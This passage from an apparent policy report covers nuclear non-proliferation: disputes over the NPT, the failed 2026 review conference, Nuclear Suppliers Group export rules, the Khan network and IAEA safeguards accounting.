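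Alliances are another explanation. In an article reviewed in the same forum, the historian Francis Gavin argues that preventing proliferation was a central aim of American strategy and that Washington used protection and pressure to achieve it. West Germany and Japan, which relied on American protection, signed early but did not ratify until 1975 and 1976. Brands wonders how much of the credit belongs to the American guarantee and how much to the troops stationed there to support it.

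The pressure was also selective. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said of American objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being".

Access to nuclear technology was a weaker reason to join the treaty than is usually claimed, because Article III lets suppliers sell to states outside the treaty as long as safeguards cover the material involved. A government could buy a reactor without joining the treaty or opening the rest of its nuclear industry to inspection. Suppliers later closed much of this gap through their own export rules.

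These explanations fit different states, and Coe and Vaynman's usefully combines several of them. They find support for it in a data set on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. Such data can show that the superpowers punished holdouts, but they are weaker evidence of why most states joined without incident.

If superpower cooperation held the non-proliferation system together, its decline is worrying. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that competition between the United States, China and Russia is eroding the system.

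### Is there a right to enrich uranium?

Article IV refers to an "inalienable right" to develop "research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes", but does not mention enrichment or reprocessing.

Iran and many non-aligned states hold that the Article IV right to peaceful nuclear energy covers the whole fuel cycle. They point out that members must be able to exercise it "without discrimination", and that Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil all have enrichment plants. American governments have often replied that the treaty does not mention a right to enrich, and that members have rights under Article IV only if they respect the ban on acquiring weapons.

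The wider reading fits the text better. Article III protects trade in equipment for the "processing, use or production of nuclear material for peaceful purposes", wording that is hard to read as excluding fuel production. In 1968 William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, told the Senate that safeguarded enrichment for a peaceful programme would not violate Article II. Three of the five review outcomes that UNIDIR compared also mention respect for states' energy policies.

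But even if states are free to enrich uranium, no one is obliged to sell them the equipment, and suppliers have kept the number of enrichment plants low by refusing to sell it. The UN Security Council can also order a state to stop enriching, as it did with Iran in 2006.

Article IV is hardest to apply to a state that has hidden nuclear work from inspectors. It makes the right to peaceful nuclear energy conditional on Articles I and II but does not mention the safeguards in Article III. A state can therefore argue that it keeps the right to enrich uranium even after breaking its safeguards agreement. Other governments can answer that the secrecy is evidence of a weapons purpose, which would violate Article II.

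### Nuclear sharing

The United States keeps nuclear bombs in several NATO countries, whose air forces train to deliver them in a war. Critics, including many non-aligned states, say this violates the treaty's bans on transferring and receiving control over nuclear weapons.

NATO responds that American forces keep custody of the bombs in peacetime, so no transfer occurs. In the 1960s American officials added that a transfer would happen only after a decision to go to war, when the treaty would no longer apply. They explained this interpretation to their allies and to the Soviet Union before the treaty opened for signature, so it is difficult to call the practice a later evasion.

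The treaty's text gives NATO's position less support. It has no exception for war, and Article I bans transfers of control made "directly, or indirectly". An arrangement that prepares pilots from non-nuclear states to drop nuclear bombs is hard to reconcile with those states' promise never to receive them, even if it is legal until a bomb is handed over.

Russia long criticised NATO's nuclear sharing, but in 2023 it announced that it was stationing nuclear weapons in Belarus and defended the move by citing decades of American practice. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that several Western European states at the conference defended nuclear sharing as compatible with the letter of the treaty.

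### What does the promise to disarm require?

Article VI requires members to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. It does not explicitly require them to reach agreement. In a non-binding 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice interpreted the article more strictly, advising unanimously that states must bring disarmament negotiations to a conclusion.

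Western nuclear powers and their allies treat disarmament as a distant aim. In April 2026 the G7 (2026) called the elimination of nuclear weapons an "ultimate goal" and said that these weapons should deter aggression for as long as they exist. It also credited the treaty with enabling large cuts in nuclear arsenals since the Cold War and criticised the Chinese and Russian build-ups.

The five nuclear-weapon states also disagree about who should act first. Flatoff and Kimball report that the United States proposed talks among all five in 2026. China's representative dismissed the proposal as an attempt by the country with the largest arsenal to shift its responsibility onto others, although Russia's stockpile is somewhat larger by most estimates. China and Russia wanted the United States to consider keeping the limits of New START, the last treaty capping American and Russian strategic weapons,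 for a year after it expired in February 2026.

Non-aligned states and other critics regard Article VI as an obligation that the nuclear powers should have met long ago. In 2000 all members, including the nuclear powers, agreed on 13 practical steps towards disarmament, but several nuclear powers disavowed them at the next conference. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, argues that none of the treaty's five nuclear powers can credibly claim to be complying, and notes that no nuclear-armed states are negotiating limits on their arsenals.

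Kimball directs an organisation that campaigns for arms control, but his point holds even if Article VI requires only negotiation. The United States and Russia could once cite decades of talks and treaties in their defence. That defence is weaker now that New START has lapsed without a successor. Britain, France and China have never negotiated limits on their arsenals.

Some governments have given up waiting for the nuclear-armed states to disarm. In 2017 they adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans its members from developing, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use the weapons. It took effect in 2021 and has 75 members and 26 further signatories, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). No nuclear-armed state has joined, so the ban does not bind any of them.

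Supporters see the ban treaty as a way to carry out Article VI and to make nuclear weapons as unacceptable as chemical ones. Nuclear powers object that it ignores the threats that deterrence is meant to prevent. The treaty's first review conference ended on 4 December 2026 with a declaration attacking the "fallacy" of nuclear deterrence, according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). The nuclear powers were absent, which made consensus easier to reach. Members adopted the declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

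### Review conferences and the consensus rule

The NPT's members argue about its meaning at review conferences held every five years. They seek consensus mostly by custom. Hartwell and Spilman (2026) point out in *The False Binary* that the treaty provides for a review but does not require a final document.

The draft rules for the 2026 conference, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), allow a vote. Delegates must first exhaust all efforts at consensus, and the president must then delay the vote for 48 hours. After that, two-thirds of those voting can adopt a text, if they include a majority of the participating states. Every conference has still sought a consensus document. Outvoting the nuclear powers would achieve little, because only they can carry out the disarmament measures.

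| Year | Agreed final document | What shaped the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Yes | A short text by the president, with states' reservations attached |
| 1980 | No | Slow progress on disarmament |
| 1985 | Yes | The text openly recorded disagreement over a test ban |
| 1990 | No | The test ban |
| 1995 | No | Members extended the treaty but could not agree on a review |
| 2000 | Yes | The 13 steps |
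| 2005 | No | The United States would not treat the 13 steps as a baseline |
| 2010 | Yes | An agreed action plan, with a review of past events in the president's name |
| 2015 | No | A proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction |
| 2022 | No | Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant |
| 2026 | No | Iran |

The great powers can sometimes agree even when their relations are bad. In 1985, nuclear arsenals were near their Cold War peak, and Israel had recently destroyed a safeguarded reactor in Iraq. The United States and the Soviet Union still worked together to reach consensus, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

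### The 2026 conference

The eleventh review conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, a few months after the United States and Israel had attacked Iran for the second time. Its president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, tried to avoid the usual last-minute rush by circulating a "Draft Zero" on 6 May, in the second week. In 2022, delegates had not seen a comparable text until the final week. According to *The Clock Ticks Down* (Elbahtimy 2026), delegations responded with amendments that restated their national positions. When Viet took them through a later draft paragraph by paragraph, two full sessions were not enough to finish the preamble, and he moved the talks behind closed doors.

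Viet later spoke of four versions of the text, while Flatoff and Kimball count five drafts, apparently because they include Draft Zero. The text shrank from 13 pages to eight as Viet removed whatever delegations could not accept. By the last version he had dropped the paragraphs on nuclear sharing and North Korea and the safety principles for Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia power plant, which Russia occupies. According to the United Nations account of the closing session, other cuts included references to the urgency of disarmament, a successor to New START and a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. The drafters also removed a statement that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle the nuclear powers to keep their weapons indefinitely.

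According to Flatoff and Kimball, the five nuclear powers disagreed about much else but worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. They did not always succeed. Most members insisted on keeping support for the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests, despite American opposition.

One paragraph remained in brackets because delegates had not agreed on it. It expressed concern about breaches of safeguards agreements and ended with the words "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran rejected this and also objected that the text no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites.

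The disputed words added little to Iran's obligations, since Article II already forbids it to acquire nuclear weapons. Only the word "never" went further, because a member can lawfully leave the treaty. The dispute was mainly about singling out Iran without condemning the countries that had bombed it.

Viet could have put the text forward and made the objectors block it in public. He decided not to, saying he wanted to remain neutral, and announced that no agreement was possible. The American delegate then accused Iran of holding the members "hostage". He proposed adopting the part on improving future reviews as a separate decision, but Russia and China objected.

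A compromise on Iran probably would not have saved the conference. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, thinks several other disputes could also have blocked the draft, and found many of the treaty's traditional supporters indifferent to such a weak text. Chatham House considers Iran the main cause of the failure but also names the disputes over North Korea and Zaporizhzhia.

### What a failed conference changes

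A failed review conference changes very little in law, as Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, pointed out on the final day. The commitments made in 1995, 2000 and 2010 remain on record, although the conference did not reaffirm them.

The members did lose an opportunity to clarify the treaty. Under the general law of treaties, an agreement among all the parties can guide the interpretation of an unclear text, and a consensus document may serve as evidence of such an agreement. Without one, the disputes over enrichment and disarmament remain unresolved. The draft would also have required the next conference, in 2031, to hold a structured discussion of the nuclear powers' reports on their own conduct.

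Observers disagree about the political effect of three consecutive failures. Elbahtimy argues that they weaken the treaty, because treaties depend on their members' continued acceptance. Hartwell and Spilman cite an earlier assessment that found little correlation between agreed documents and what happened afterwards. The fate of the 13 steps supports their doubts, since even the most celebrated consensus bound the nuclear powers for less than five years. But the failures may reveal a loss of support even if they did not cause it. A better test of support is whether governments start to hedge, for example by refusing stricter inspections or preparing to leave the treaty.

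## How do the Nuclear Suppliers Group and other export controls limit supply?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires safeguards on exports of equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear work, but it does not list this equipment. Exporting countries needed a common list, because a government that read the phrase strictly would lose sales to one that read it loosely.

Fifteen supplier states met informally in Vienna between 1971 and 1974 under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger. This group, the Zangger Committee, drew up a "trigger list" of items whose export requires IAEA safeguards. A working paper in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' briefing book gives the committee's conditions for sales to non-nuclear-weapon states outside the treaty. The buyer may not divert the material to explosives, must accept safeguards on what it receives, and may not pass it to another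 such state that refuses safeguards. The committee now has 39 members. In November 2025 it clarified that its controls on heavy water, which some reactors need, apply only to exports for reactor use.

These rules still let a buyer outside the treaty build an uninspected plant beside its safeguarded one. France, a major exporter, did not join the committee because it rejected the treaty.

### India's test and the first suppliers' meetings

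On 18 May 1974 India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water. In *Finally a functional regime*, a history that draws on newly opened British archives, Stewart (2025) notes that no safeguards applied to the reactor, partly because Canada had agreed to supply it before the IAEA existed.

Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, decided to bring the main nuclear exporters together. In 1975 Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United States and West Germany began meeting in London. This "London Club" became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG).

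The United States, Britain and Canada wanted to sell only to states that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activities, which would have excluded India. France would agree only to common rules that kept suppliers from winning orders by demanding less of buyers. The guidelines that fifteen governments published in 1978 therefore required safeguards only on the goods sold, not on the rest of the buyer's nuclear industry. By then the Nuclear Suppliers Group had stopped holding full meetings, and it did not resume them until March 1991.

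In the 1970s Pakistan was buying equipment for an enrichment plant, mostly ordinary industrial goods that no nuclear list covered. By 1976 British officials knew that it might be seeking inverters. These electrical devices have many industrial uses, and some can drive centrifuges. Britain did not decide to control their export until 1978, the year Pakistan got its first centrifuges working, and then had to ask other manufacturing countries to do the same. A British trade official accepted the decision but doubted that it would work and worried about its effect on ordinary trade.

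Stewart thinks the NSG would probably have coordinated such controls if it had kept meeting. That is plausible, but the archives he used also suggest that Britain might have avoided the group anyway. British officials were wary of discussing Pakistan with the Soviet Union, and France preferred informal contacts.

After the 1991 Gulf War it emerged that Iraq, a member of the NPT, had imported dual-use goods for a secret weapons programme, which prompted the NSG to tighten its rules. France was also dropping its objections and joined the treaty in 1992. That April, in Warsaw, the NSG made comprehensive safeguards a condition of new nuclear sales to states without nuclear weapons. It also adopted guidelines for dual-use goods and a system for sharing information about refused exports.

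### Two lists and two sets of rules

The NSG has 48 member governments, including the United States, Russia and China. The group describes its two sets of guidelines in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026).

| | Part 1: nuclear items | Part 2: dual-use items |
|---|---|---|
| First published | 1978 | 1992 |
| Covers | Nuclear material, reactors, and equipment made specially for the fuel cycle | Industrial equipment, materials and instruments that also have other uses |
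| Comprehensive safeguards agreement | A condition for states without nuclear weapons, with narrow exceptions | One factor among several |
| Promises before the sale | Formal assurances from the buyer's government | A statement of use from the end user and an assurance against weapons use |
| Resale | Same assurances from the next recipient, plus the supplier's consent for the most sensitive items | Supplier's consent, if the first recipient's country does not follow the guidelines |

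Part 1 also requires physical protection to make the goods hard to steal. The condition on comprehensive safeguards has two exceptions: a supplier may sell what is essential for the safe operation of an existing plant, and it may honour agreements that it made before April 1992, or before it adopted the guidelines if that was later. In 1994, after Iraq had shown that NPT membership did not prove good intentions, members added a broader rule, the "Non-Proliferation Principle". Under this rule, a supplier should refuse a sale unless it is satisfied that the sale will not contribute to proliferation, even when the buyer meets every other condition.

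Enrichment and reprocessing plants get stricter treatment because they can produce weapon material directly. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023) call for restraint in exporting them and list six minimum criteria. The buyer must, for example, belong to the NPT and comply with it fully, have effective export controls, and not be the subject of an unresolved IAEA report of a serious safeguards breach. It also needs an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, or, until it has one, a regional inspection arrangement.

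Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, a supplier of an enrichment plant should seek a binding promise that the plant will not enrich uranium above 20 per cent. It should also try to deliver equipment that the customer can run but not copy. The guidelines encourage shared ownership of the plant with the supplier or other countries, a more limited version of the 1946 plan for international ownership. Members reviewed enrichment technology and commercial practice in 2024 and left the arrangements for new technologies unchanged (Tropepi, 2026, *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi, on behalf of the Chair*).

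If the IAEA's Board finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, the suppliers are supposed to meet within a month to compare policies and agree on a response. The group supports suspending nuclear sales in such cases, but each government decides for itself.

### One licence application, test by test

Dual-use goods are harder to judge, since most buyers want them for ordinary reasons. Suppose a manufacturer in a member state wants to sell a high-precision machine tool to an engineering company abroad, which says it will use the tool to make parts for water pumps. The manufacturer applies to its own government for a licence, and an official assesses the application against the factors in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023).

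| Test | What the official finds | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Is the machine on the dual-use list? | Yes | It needs a licence |
| Does the buyer's country belong to the NPT or a similar treaty, with safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities? | Yes | Favourable |
| If it is outside those treaties, does it have nuclear plants without safeguards? | Does not apply | None |
| Does the machine suit the stated use, and the use suit the buyer? | It is far more precise than pump parts require, and the company has never made pumps | Unfavourable |
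| Will anyone use it for enrichment or reprocessing? | The buyer says no | Uncertain |
| Does the country's government support non-proliferation and meet its obligations? | Yes | Favourable |
| Has the buyer taken part in secret or illegal purchasing? | No record of it | Slightly favourable |
| Has a government refused this buyer before, or has the buyer diverted earlier goods? | Another member refused it a similar machine last year | Unfavourable |
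| Is there a risk of diversion to nuclear terrorism? | No sign of it | Favourable |
| Could the machine leave the country because its export controls are weak? | Customs officers rarely check goods in transit | Unfavourable |

The guidelines do not weight these factors, so the official has to decide whether they add up to an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to a nuclear explosive or to a nuclear plant outside safeguards. Before approving the sale, the government should also obtain a statement of how and where the buyer will use the machine, and a promise that neither the machine nor any copy will be used for either purpose. If the buyer's country does not follow the guidelines, the supplier should secure the right to approve any resale to a third country.

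In this case the official must also consult the government that refused the earlier sale. Suppose that government explains that the buyer's delivery address belonged to a freight company. The official refuses the licence and sends the other members a notice of denial. If the buyer approaches a manufacturer in another member state, that state should consult the official's government before approving the same item. It may still approve the sale, because the official's government has no veto.

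The buyer might instead ask for a slightly less precise machine that is not on the list. Members closed part of this loophole in 2004 with a "catch-all" rule, which says national law should require a licence even for an unlisted item if it is or may be intended for use in connection with a nuclear explosive. The rule depends on somebody noticing the suspicious purpose. It is also narrower than the rule for listed goods, because it does not expressly mention nuclear plants outside safeguards, although members can write a broader rule into their own laws.

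### How the lists treat software and knowledge

Tropepi points out that the NPT's export clause covers material and equipment, but not design information for a reactor. The NSG covers such information as "technology", which it defines as specific information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item. This can be technical data, such as blueprints and manuals, or technical assistance, such as training and consulting. The definition includes some tacit knowledge, so an experienced engineer who teaches a centrifuge team abroad is transferring technology even if she brings no documents.

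Technology directly connected to a listed item should receive as much scrutiny as the item itself, but only "to the extent permitted by national legislation". The same applies to software for nuclear items. The dual-use list has its own entries for software, including some programs that control machine tools.

Several things fall outside these controls:

- **Information and software in the public domain.** This means anything available with no restriction on passing it further. Copyright does not count as such a restriction.
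- **Basic scientific research.** The work must aim mainly at new knowledge of fundamental principles, not at a practical goal.
- **Ordinary retail software.** Under the dual-use rules, this is software that shops sell from stock without restriction and that users can install without much help.

A licence for a dual-use machine also covers the minimum information and software (but not source code) that the buyer needs to install, operate, maintain and repair it. This includes bug fixes that do not improve the machine's performance.

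Because the guidelines exclude information in the public domain, they control knowledge only until it is published. A design document needs a licence while its owner restricts access, but not once it is freely available, even though its contents are just as useful. Controls on goods have no such limit, and a centrifuge component remains on the list however many people own one. The exclusion is sensible, since licensing cannot undo the release of a document that anyone can copy. National legislation determines whether the first person to publish the document has broken the law.

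### Who makes sure that members comply?

The NSG has no inspectors, court, secretariat or general budget. Japan's mission in Vienna handles the paperwork, the United States runs the information-sharing system and Germany hosts the public website. Reitmann explains in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025) that the group neither checks whether members apply the guidelines correctly nor decides on exports collectively.

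Export controls depend on national law. In the United States, for example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses nuclear equipment and material, the Department of Energy controls nuclear technology and assistance, and the Department of Commerce handles dual-use goods, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*.

Changing the guidelines requires consensus, so any one of the 48 members can block an amendment. The group publishes agreed changes to its control lists every year and sends them to the IAEA in a batch every three years, according to slides that the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) presented at the NPT conference in May. The latest batch appeared on 21 April 2026. Each government chooses whether to act on the yearly notice or wait for the batch, so members' lists can differ for a few years.

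Reitmann considers the decline of information sharing a more serious problem. Members that now regard each other as rivals are reluctant to share what they know about suspicious buyers, and a buyer refused by one member has a better chance with another that doesn't know the reasons. The IAEA would also like to see the notices of denial, which could help it detect secret programmes, but members have not agreed, partly because some fear the notices would reveal commercial secrets.

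### The Khan network

A. Q. Khan exposed the limits of controls that only some countries apply. In the 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco, the European enrichment company. According to Stewart, he gave Pakistan Urenco's centrifuge designs in 1974, returned home the following year to run its enrichment programme, and used his contacts among Urenco's suppliers to equip it.

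From the late 1980s Khan and his associates turned this buying operation into a selling one. They supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, and gave Libya a weapon design. A factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts for Libya, and its owners later said they had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Traders in Dubai forwarded the goods. In October 2003 American and European authorities diverted a German-owned ship carrying parts from Malaysia to Libya. Libya gave up its programme two months later. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004 and received a pardon the next day.

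The network relied more on differences between countries' export controls than on gaps in the control lists. Parts made specifically for centrifuges were already on the NSG's trigger list, but Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates were not NSG members and had inadequate export controls. The network also divided the work among several countries, so a supplier might see only one component and a plausible explanation for it. Pakistan's government failed to stop A. Q. Khan, its most famous scientist, possibly because it did not try hard enough, and how much its leaders knew is still disputed.

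The Khan case does not prove that export controls are useless. Khan's customers paid high prices, waited years and received incomplete goods, and Libya never got a working plant. Controls may have caused some of these problems, though Libya's weak institutions probably contributed too. If Kemp is right that most states could build basic centrifuges at home, such controls can only delay proliferation.

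### A rule for every country

The UN Security Council closed part of the gap in April 2004 with Resolution 1540, which binds every UN member, including those outside the NPT and the NSG. States must prohibit private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and they must "take and enforce effective measures" to control related materials at home and at their borders. The duty covers exports, goods in transit and brokers, the middlemen Khan had relied on.

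The resolution does not prescribe a control list, and the committee that monitors it can ask for reports and arrange help but cannot punish anyone. Many smaller states save effort by copying an existing system. Reitmann notes that the European Union's regulation, which combines the lists of the main export control groups, is a popular model. Some of the world's largest shipping hubs have become examples of good practice although they do not belong to the NSG. For a small country with little industry, inspecting other countries' cargo may be a more useful contribution than licensing its own exports.

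### Exceptions for India and Pakistan

The NSG was formed in response to India's nuclear test, but in September 2008 it accepted a United States proposal to exempt India from its central condition. Members may now sell India nuclear goods for civilian plants under IAEA safeguards, although India has nuclear weapons and keeps other plants closed to inspectors. In return, India agreed to separate its civilian and military facilities, accept inspection of the civilian ones, conclude an Additional Protocol, follow the NSG's guidelines and maintain its moratorium on nuclear tests.

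Supporters could argue that India was never going to disarm, and that some inspection and responsible exports were better than none. Critics replied that India received the main commercial benefit of the treaty without joining it. Imported uranium could also free India's own limited supply for weapons. Reitmann adds that material still passes between civilian and military facilities. India's arsenal has grown since 2008, but this alone does not show that the imports caused the growth. The exception most clearly weakened the rule, because states that had given up nuclear weapons to qualify for trade saw India allowed to trade while keeping its weapons.

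India's exemption does not override the later criteria for enrichment and reprocessing technology, which require membership of the NPT. India has also failed to join the NSG because members have not reached a consensus to admit it. Members are supposed to consider whether an applicant belongs to the NPT or an equivalent treaty, but this is not an absolute requirement. Pakistan also wants to join and faces similar objections, as well as criticism of its proliferation record.

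China has supplied reactors to Pakistan without an exemption. When it joined the NSG in 2004, it claimed that an earlier agreement with Pakistan allowed it to keep selling them. According to Reitmann, other members objected that the document China cited was not a supply agreement. They had made similar objections when Russia used both exceptions in Part 1 to justify sales to India before 2008. China went on to build more reactors in Pakistan, and work on another began at the end of 2024.

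These reactors operate under IAEA safeguards, so the sales do not violate the NPT's export clause. The sales are still hard to reconcile with the NSG's rule, since a clause for honouring old contracts has covered decades of new construction. Other members could only complain, and their complaints carried less weight after they had made an exception for India, even though that exception was open and unanimous.

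### Is the group a cartel?

Developing countries have long complained that a club of suppliers decides who may have nuclear technology, citing the NPT's promise to share peaceful technology. According to *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025), three recent UN General Assembly resolutions on peaceful uses of technology expressed this complaint. They were adopted in 2021, 2022 and 2024 with growing support. China sponsored them, although it belongs to the NSG.

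The founders expected this criticism. The archives show that France opposed further meetings in the late 1970s partly because it feared outsiders would think suppliers were ganging up on them. In 1975 the group discussed admitting customers, possibly including India and Pakistan, but did not reach a decision.

The suppliers reply that the NSG does not limit the total supply or vote on individual sales, as an economic cartel might. Most members are major importers of nuclear goods and must give the same assurances as everyone else. The suppliers also say they have refused sales to few NPT members, and that nearly all refusals were to states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. Reitmann cites 2022 figures for the European Union, where controls covered 2 per cent of exports and governments refused 0.04 per cent.

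Those percentages are less reassuring than they look. They cover all kinds of controlled goods, not just nuclear ones, and refusals amount to about 2 per cent of the controlled trade. They also leave out delays and customers who never applied because they expected a refusal. But critics have little evidence of widespread harm. According to Reitmann, a 2022 report by the UN Secretary-General and a review of Resolution 1540 the same year found no such evidence.

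The complaint is strongest on enrichment and reprocessing, where the suppliers do try to keep the number of plants small. Whatever its purpose, this limit protects existing producers from competition. The complaint is also strong on procedure, because the countries that must meet the conditions had no vote on them and the meetings are confidential. For ordinary reactors, fuel and medical equipment, the evidence favours the suppliers.

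### American agreements with individual countries

A supplier can also write stricter conditions into its own treaties. American law requires a "123 agreement", named after a section of the Atomic Energy Act, before the United States can make significant nuclear exports to a country. Maletta and colleagues counted 25 such agreements in early 2025, covering 49 countries as well as the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear body. These agreements are legally binding, unlike the NSG's guidelines, and usually give the United States a say over whether the partner may enrich or reprocess the material it receives. Congress can block a new agreement, but only with enough votes to overcome a presidential veto.

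The United Arab Emirates accepted the strictest terms in 2009, when it agreed with the United States to give up all enrichment and reprocessing on its territory. Saudi Arabia has long resisted the same promise. In November 2025 the American and Saudi governments said they had completed negotiations on civil nuclear cooperation. The terms on enrichment matter beyond Saudi Arabia because the Emirates may ask to renegotiate if Washington gives another Middle Eastern country a better deal.

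South Korea has a large nuclear industry, but under a 2015 agreement with the United States it needs American consent to enrich or reprocess American-supplied material. In a joint statement in November 2025, the United States said it supported a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. It also approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered submarines, whose fuel would need a separate arrangement because the 2015 agreement excludes military uses. South Korea appears to meet the NSG's criteria for enrichment technology, so its agreement with the United States has been the tighter restriction.

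## How does the IAEA check that nuclear material is not diverted?

Most nuclear sales require the buyer to accept IAEA safeguards, so how well the export rules work depends on how well inspectors can detect cheating. A government tells the agency what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors check this account against their own measurements, seals, cameras and other information, and once a year the agency decides what it can conclude about each state.

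In most states, inspectors look for material missing from declared plants, secret production inside those plants, and plants or material that the government never declared. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) says that absolute assurance is impossible. It defines diversion under a comprehensive safeguards agreement to include removing material "for purposes unknown", so the agency does not have to prove that anyone is building a bomb.

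### Which agreement applies

What inspectors may look at depends on which of three types of agreement the state has signed.

| Agreement | Who has one | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | Non-nuclear-weapon states in the NPT | All nuclear material in peaceful activities |
| Item-specific | India, Israel and Pakistan | Only the plants, material or equipment listed in the agreement |
| Voluntary-offer | The five nuclear-weapon states | Civilian plants and material that the IAEA selects from those the state offers |

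An item-specific agreement usually follows a sale, because the supplier insists on safeguards for what it sells. The early agreements banned only military use. Since 1975 they have also explicitly banned nuclear explosives, so a country can no longer excuse a test by calling it peaceful, as India did in 1974.

Voluntary-offer agreements do little to stop proliferation, because the five states that have them already have nuclear weapons and can withdraw material from safeguards. The agreements exist partly because governments without nuclear weapons worried that inspections would put their industries at a commercial disadvantage, and the nuclear powers offered to accept some inspections too.

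A state with very little nuclear material can add a small quantities protocol to its comprehensive agreement, suspending most of the agreement's procedures. Under the original 1974 version, the state does not have to give the IAEA an opening list of its material or admit inspectors. It can hold up to ten tonnes of natural uranium on these terms. In 2005 the Board of Governors called this a weakness and approved a new version, which restores the opening list and the right to inspect. The new version is not available to a state that has decided to build a nuclear plant.

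The Board could not impose the new version of the small quantities protocol on states that had the old one. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), 13 states still had the old version in June 2025. The agency no longer draws any conclusion about these states. Most have no nuclear industry, so the practical risk is small. But Saudi Arabia, which plans to build nuclear power plants, kept its protocol until 2024.

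### What a state declares

Each plant operator keeps records of its nuclear material. A national or regional authority collects these records and reports to the IAEA. Full safeguards begin when uranium is pure enough to be enriched or made into fuel, so a comprehensive agreement does not put mines and ore-processing plants under inspection.

The state must also describe the design of each plant, including its layout, the route the material takes through it and the points where operators measure the material. Inspectors use this information to decide where to put cameras and take samples. They visit during construction and afterwards to check that the building matches the design, since an extra pipe could carry material around the measuring points. They also keep a list of the equipment the plant needs to run.

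Before 1992, a state did not have to send the IAEA preliminary design information until 180 days before nuclear material entered a new plant, so it could lawfully build most of an enrichment plant before telling the agency. The IAEA now asks for the information as soon as the government decides to build, which gives inspectors time to plan and other governments time to ask questions.

### How much material matters, and how soon

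Inspectors cannot look for every missing gram, so the IAEA plans its work around a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into the metal parts of a weapon. For this estimate, it assumes the state has already built the workshops, practised with substitute materials and finished the other parts of the bomb.

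| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts | Timeliness goal for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, in compounds or fresh fuel | As above | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent, including natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

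The uranium figures are for the weight of uranium-235, not the total weight of the uranium. At 60 per cent enrichment, about 42 kilograms of uranium contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

The timeliness goals in the last column come from *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005). The IAEA may allow longer intervals in states where it has found no sign of undeclared work. An advisory group of technical experts proposed the original detection goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and the agency accepted them on that basis. They were never legal limits, so a state breaks its agreement whether it diverts one kilogram or eight.

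### Balancing the account

Accounting for nuclear material works much like stocktaking in a warehouse. Over a fixed period, usually about a year, the operator compares what the records say should be in the plant with what is actually there. The difference is called material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 700 and ships 650. It should have 550 kilograms left. If the operator measures 546, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 4 kilograms. Somebody may have stolen it, but the scales may also be slightly wrong, or the plutonium may be stuck to the inside of the pipes. MUF is negative when a plant appears to hold more material than it should.

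At an ordinary power reactor, the fuel comes in solid assemblies with serial numbers, and inspectors can count them. Accounting is much harder at "bulk" plants, which handle nuclear material as liquid, powder or gas. These include the enrichment and reprocessing plants that matter most for weapons. Operators there must measure volumes and concentrations, and every measurement has some error.

If a reprocessing plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and its material balance has an uncertainty of 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The uncertainty grows with the size of the plant, while the amount needed for a bomb stays the same. Cochran, a physicist with an American environmental group, estimated the gap in such plants' accounts at 0.5 to 1 per cent of the material they process. He calculated that a state with a large reprocessing plant could divert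 a significant quantity in about a month without detection.

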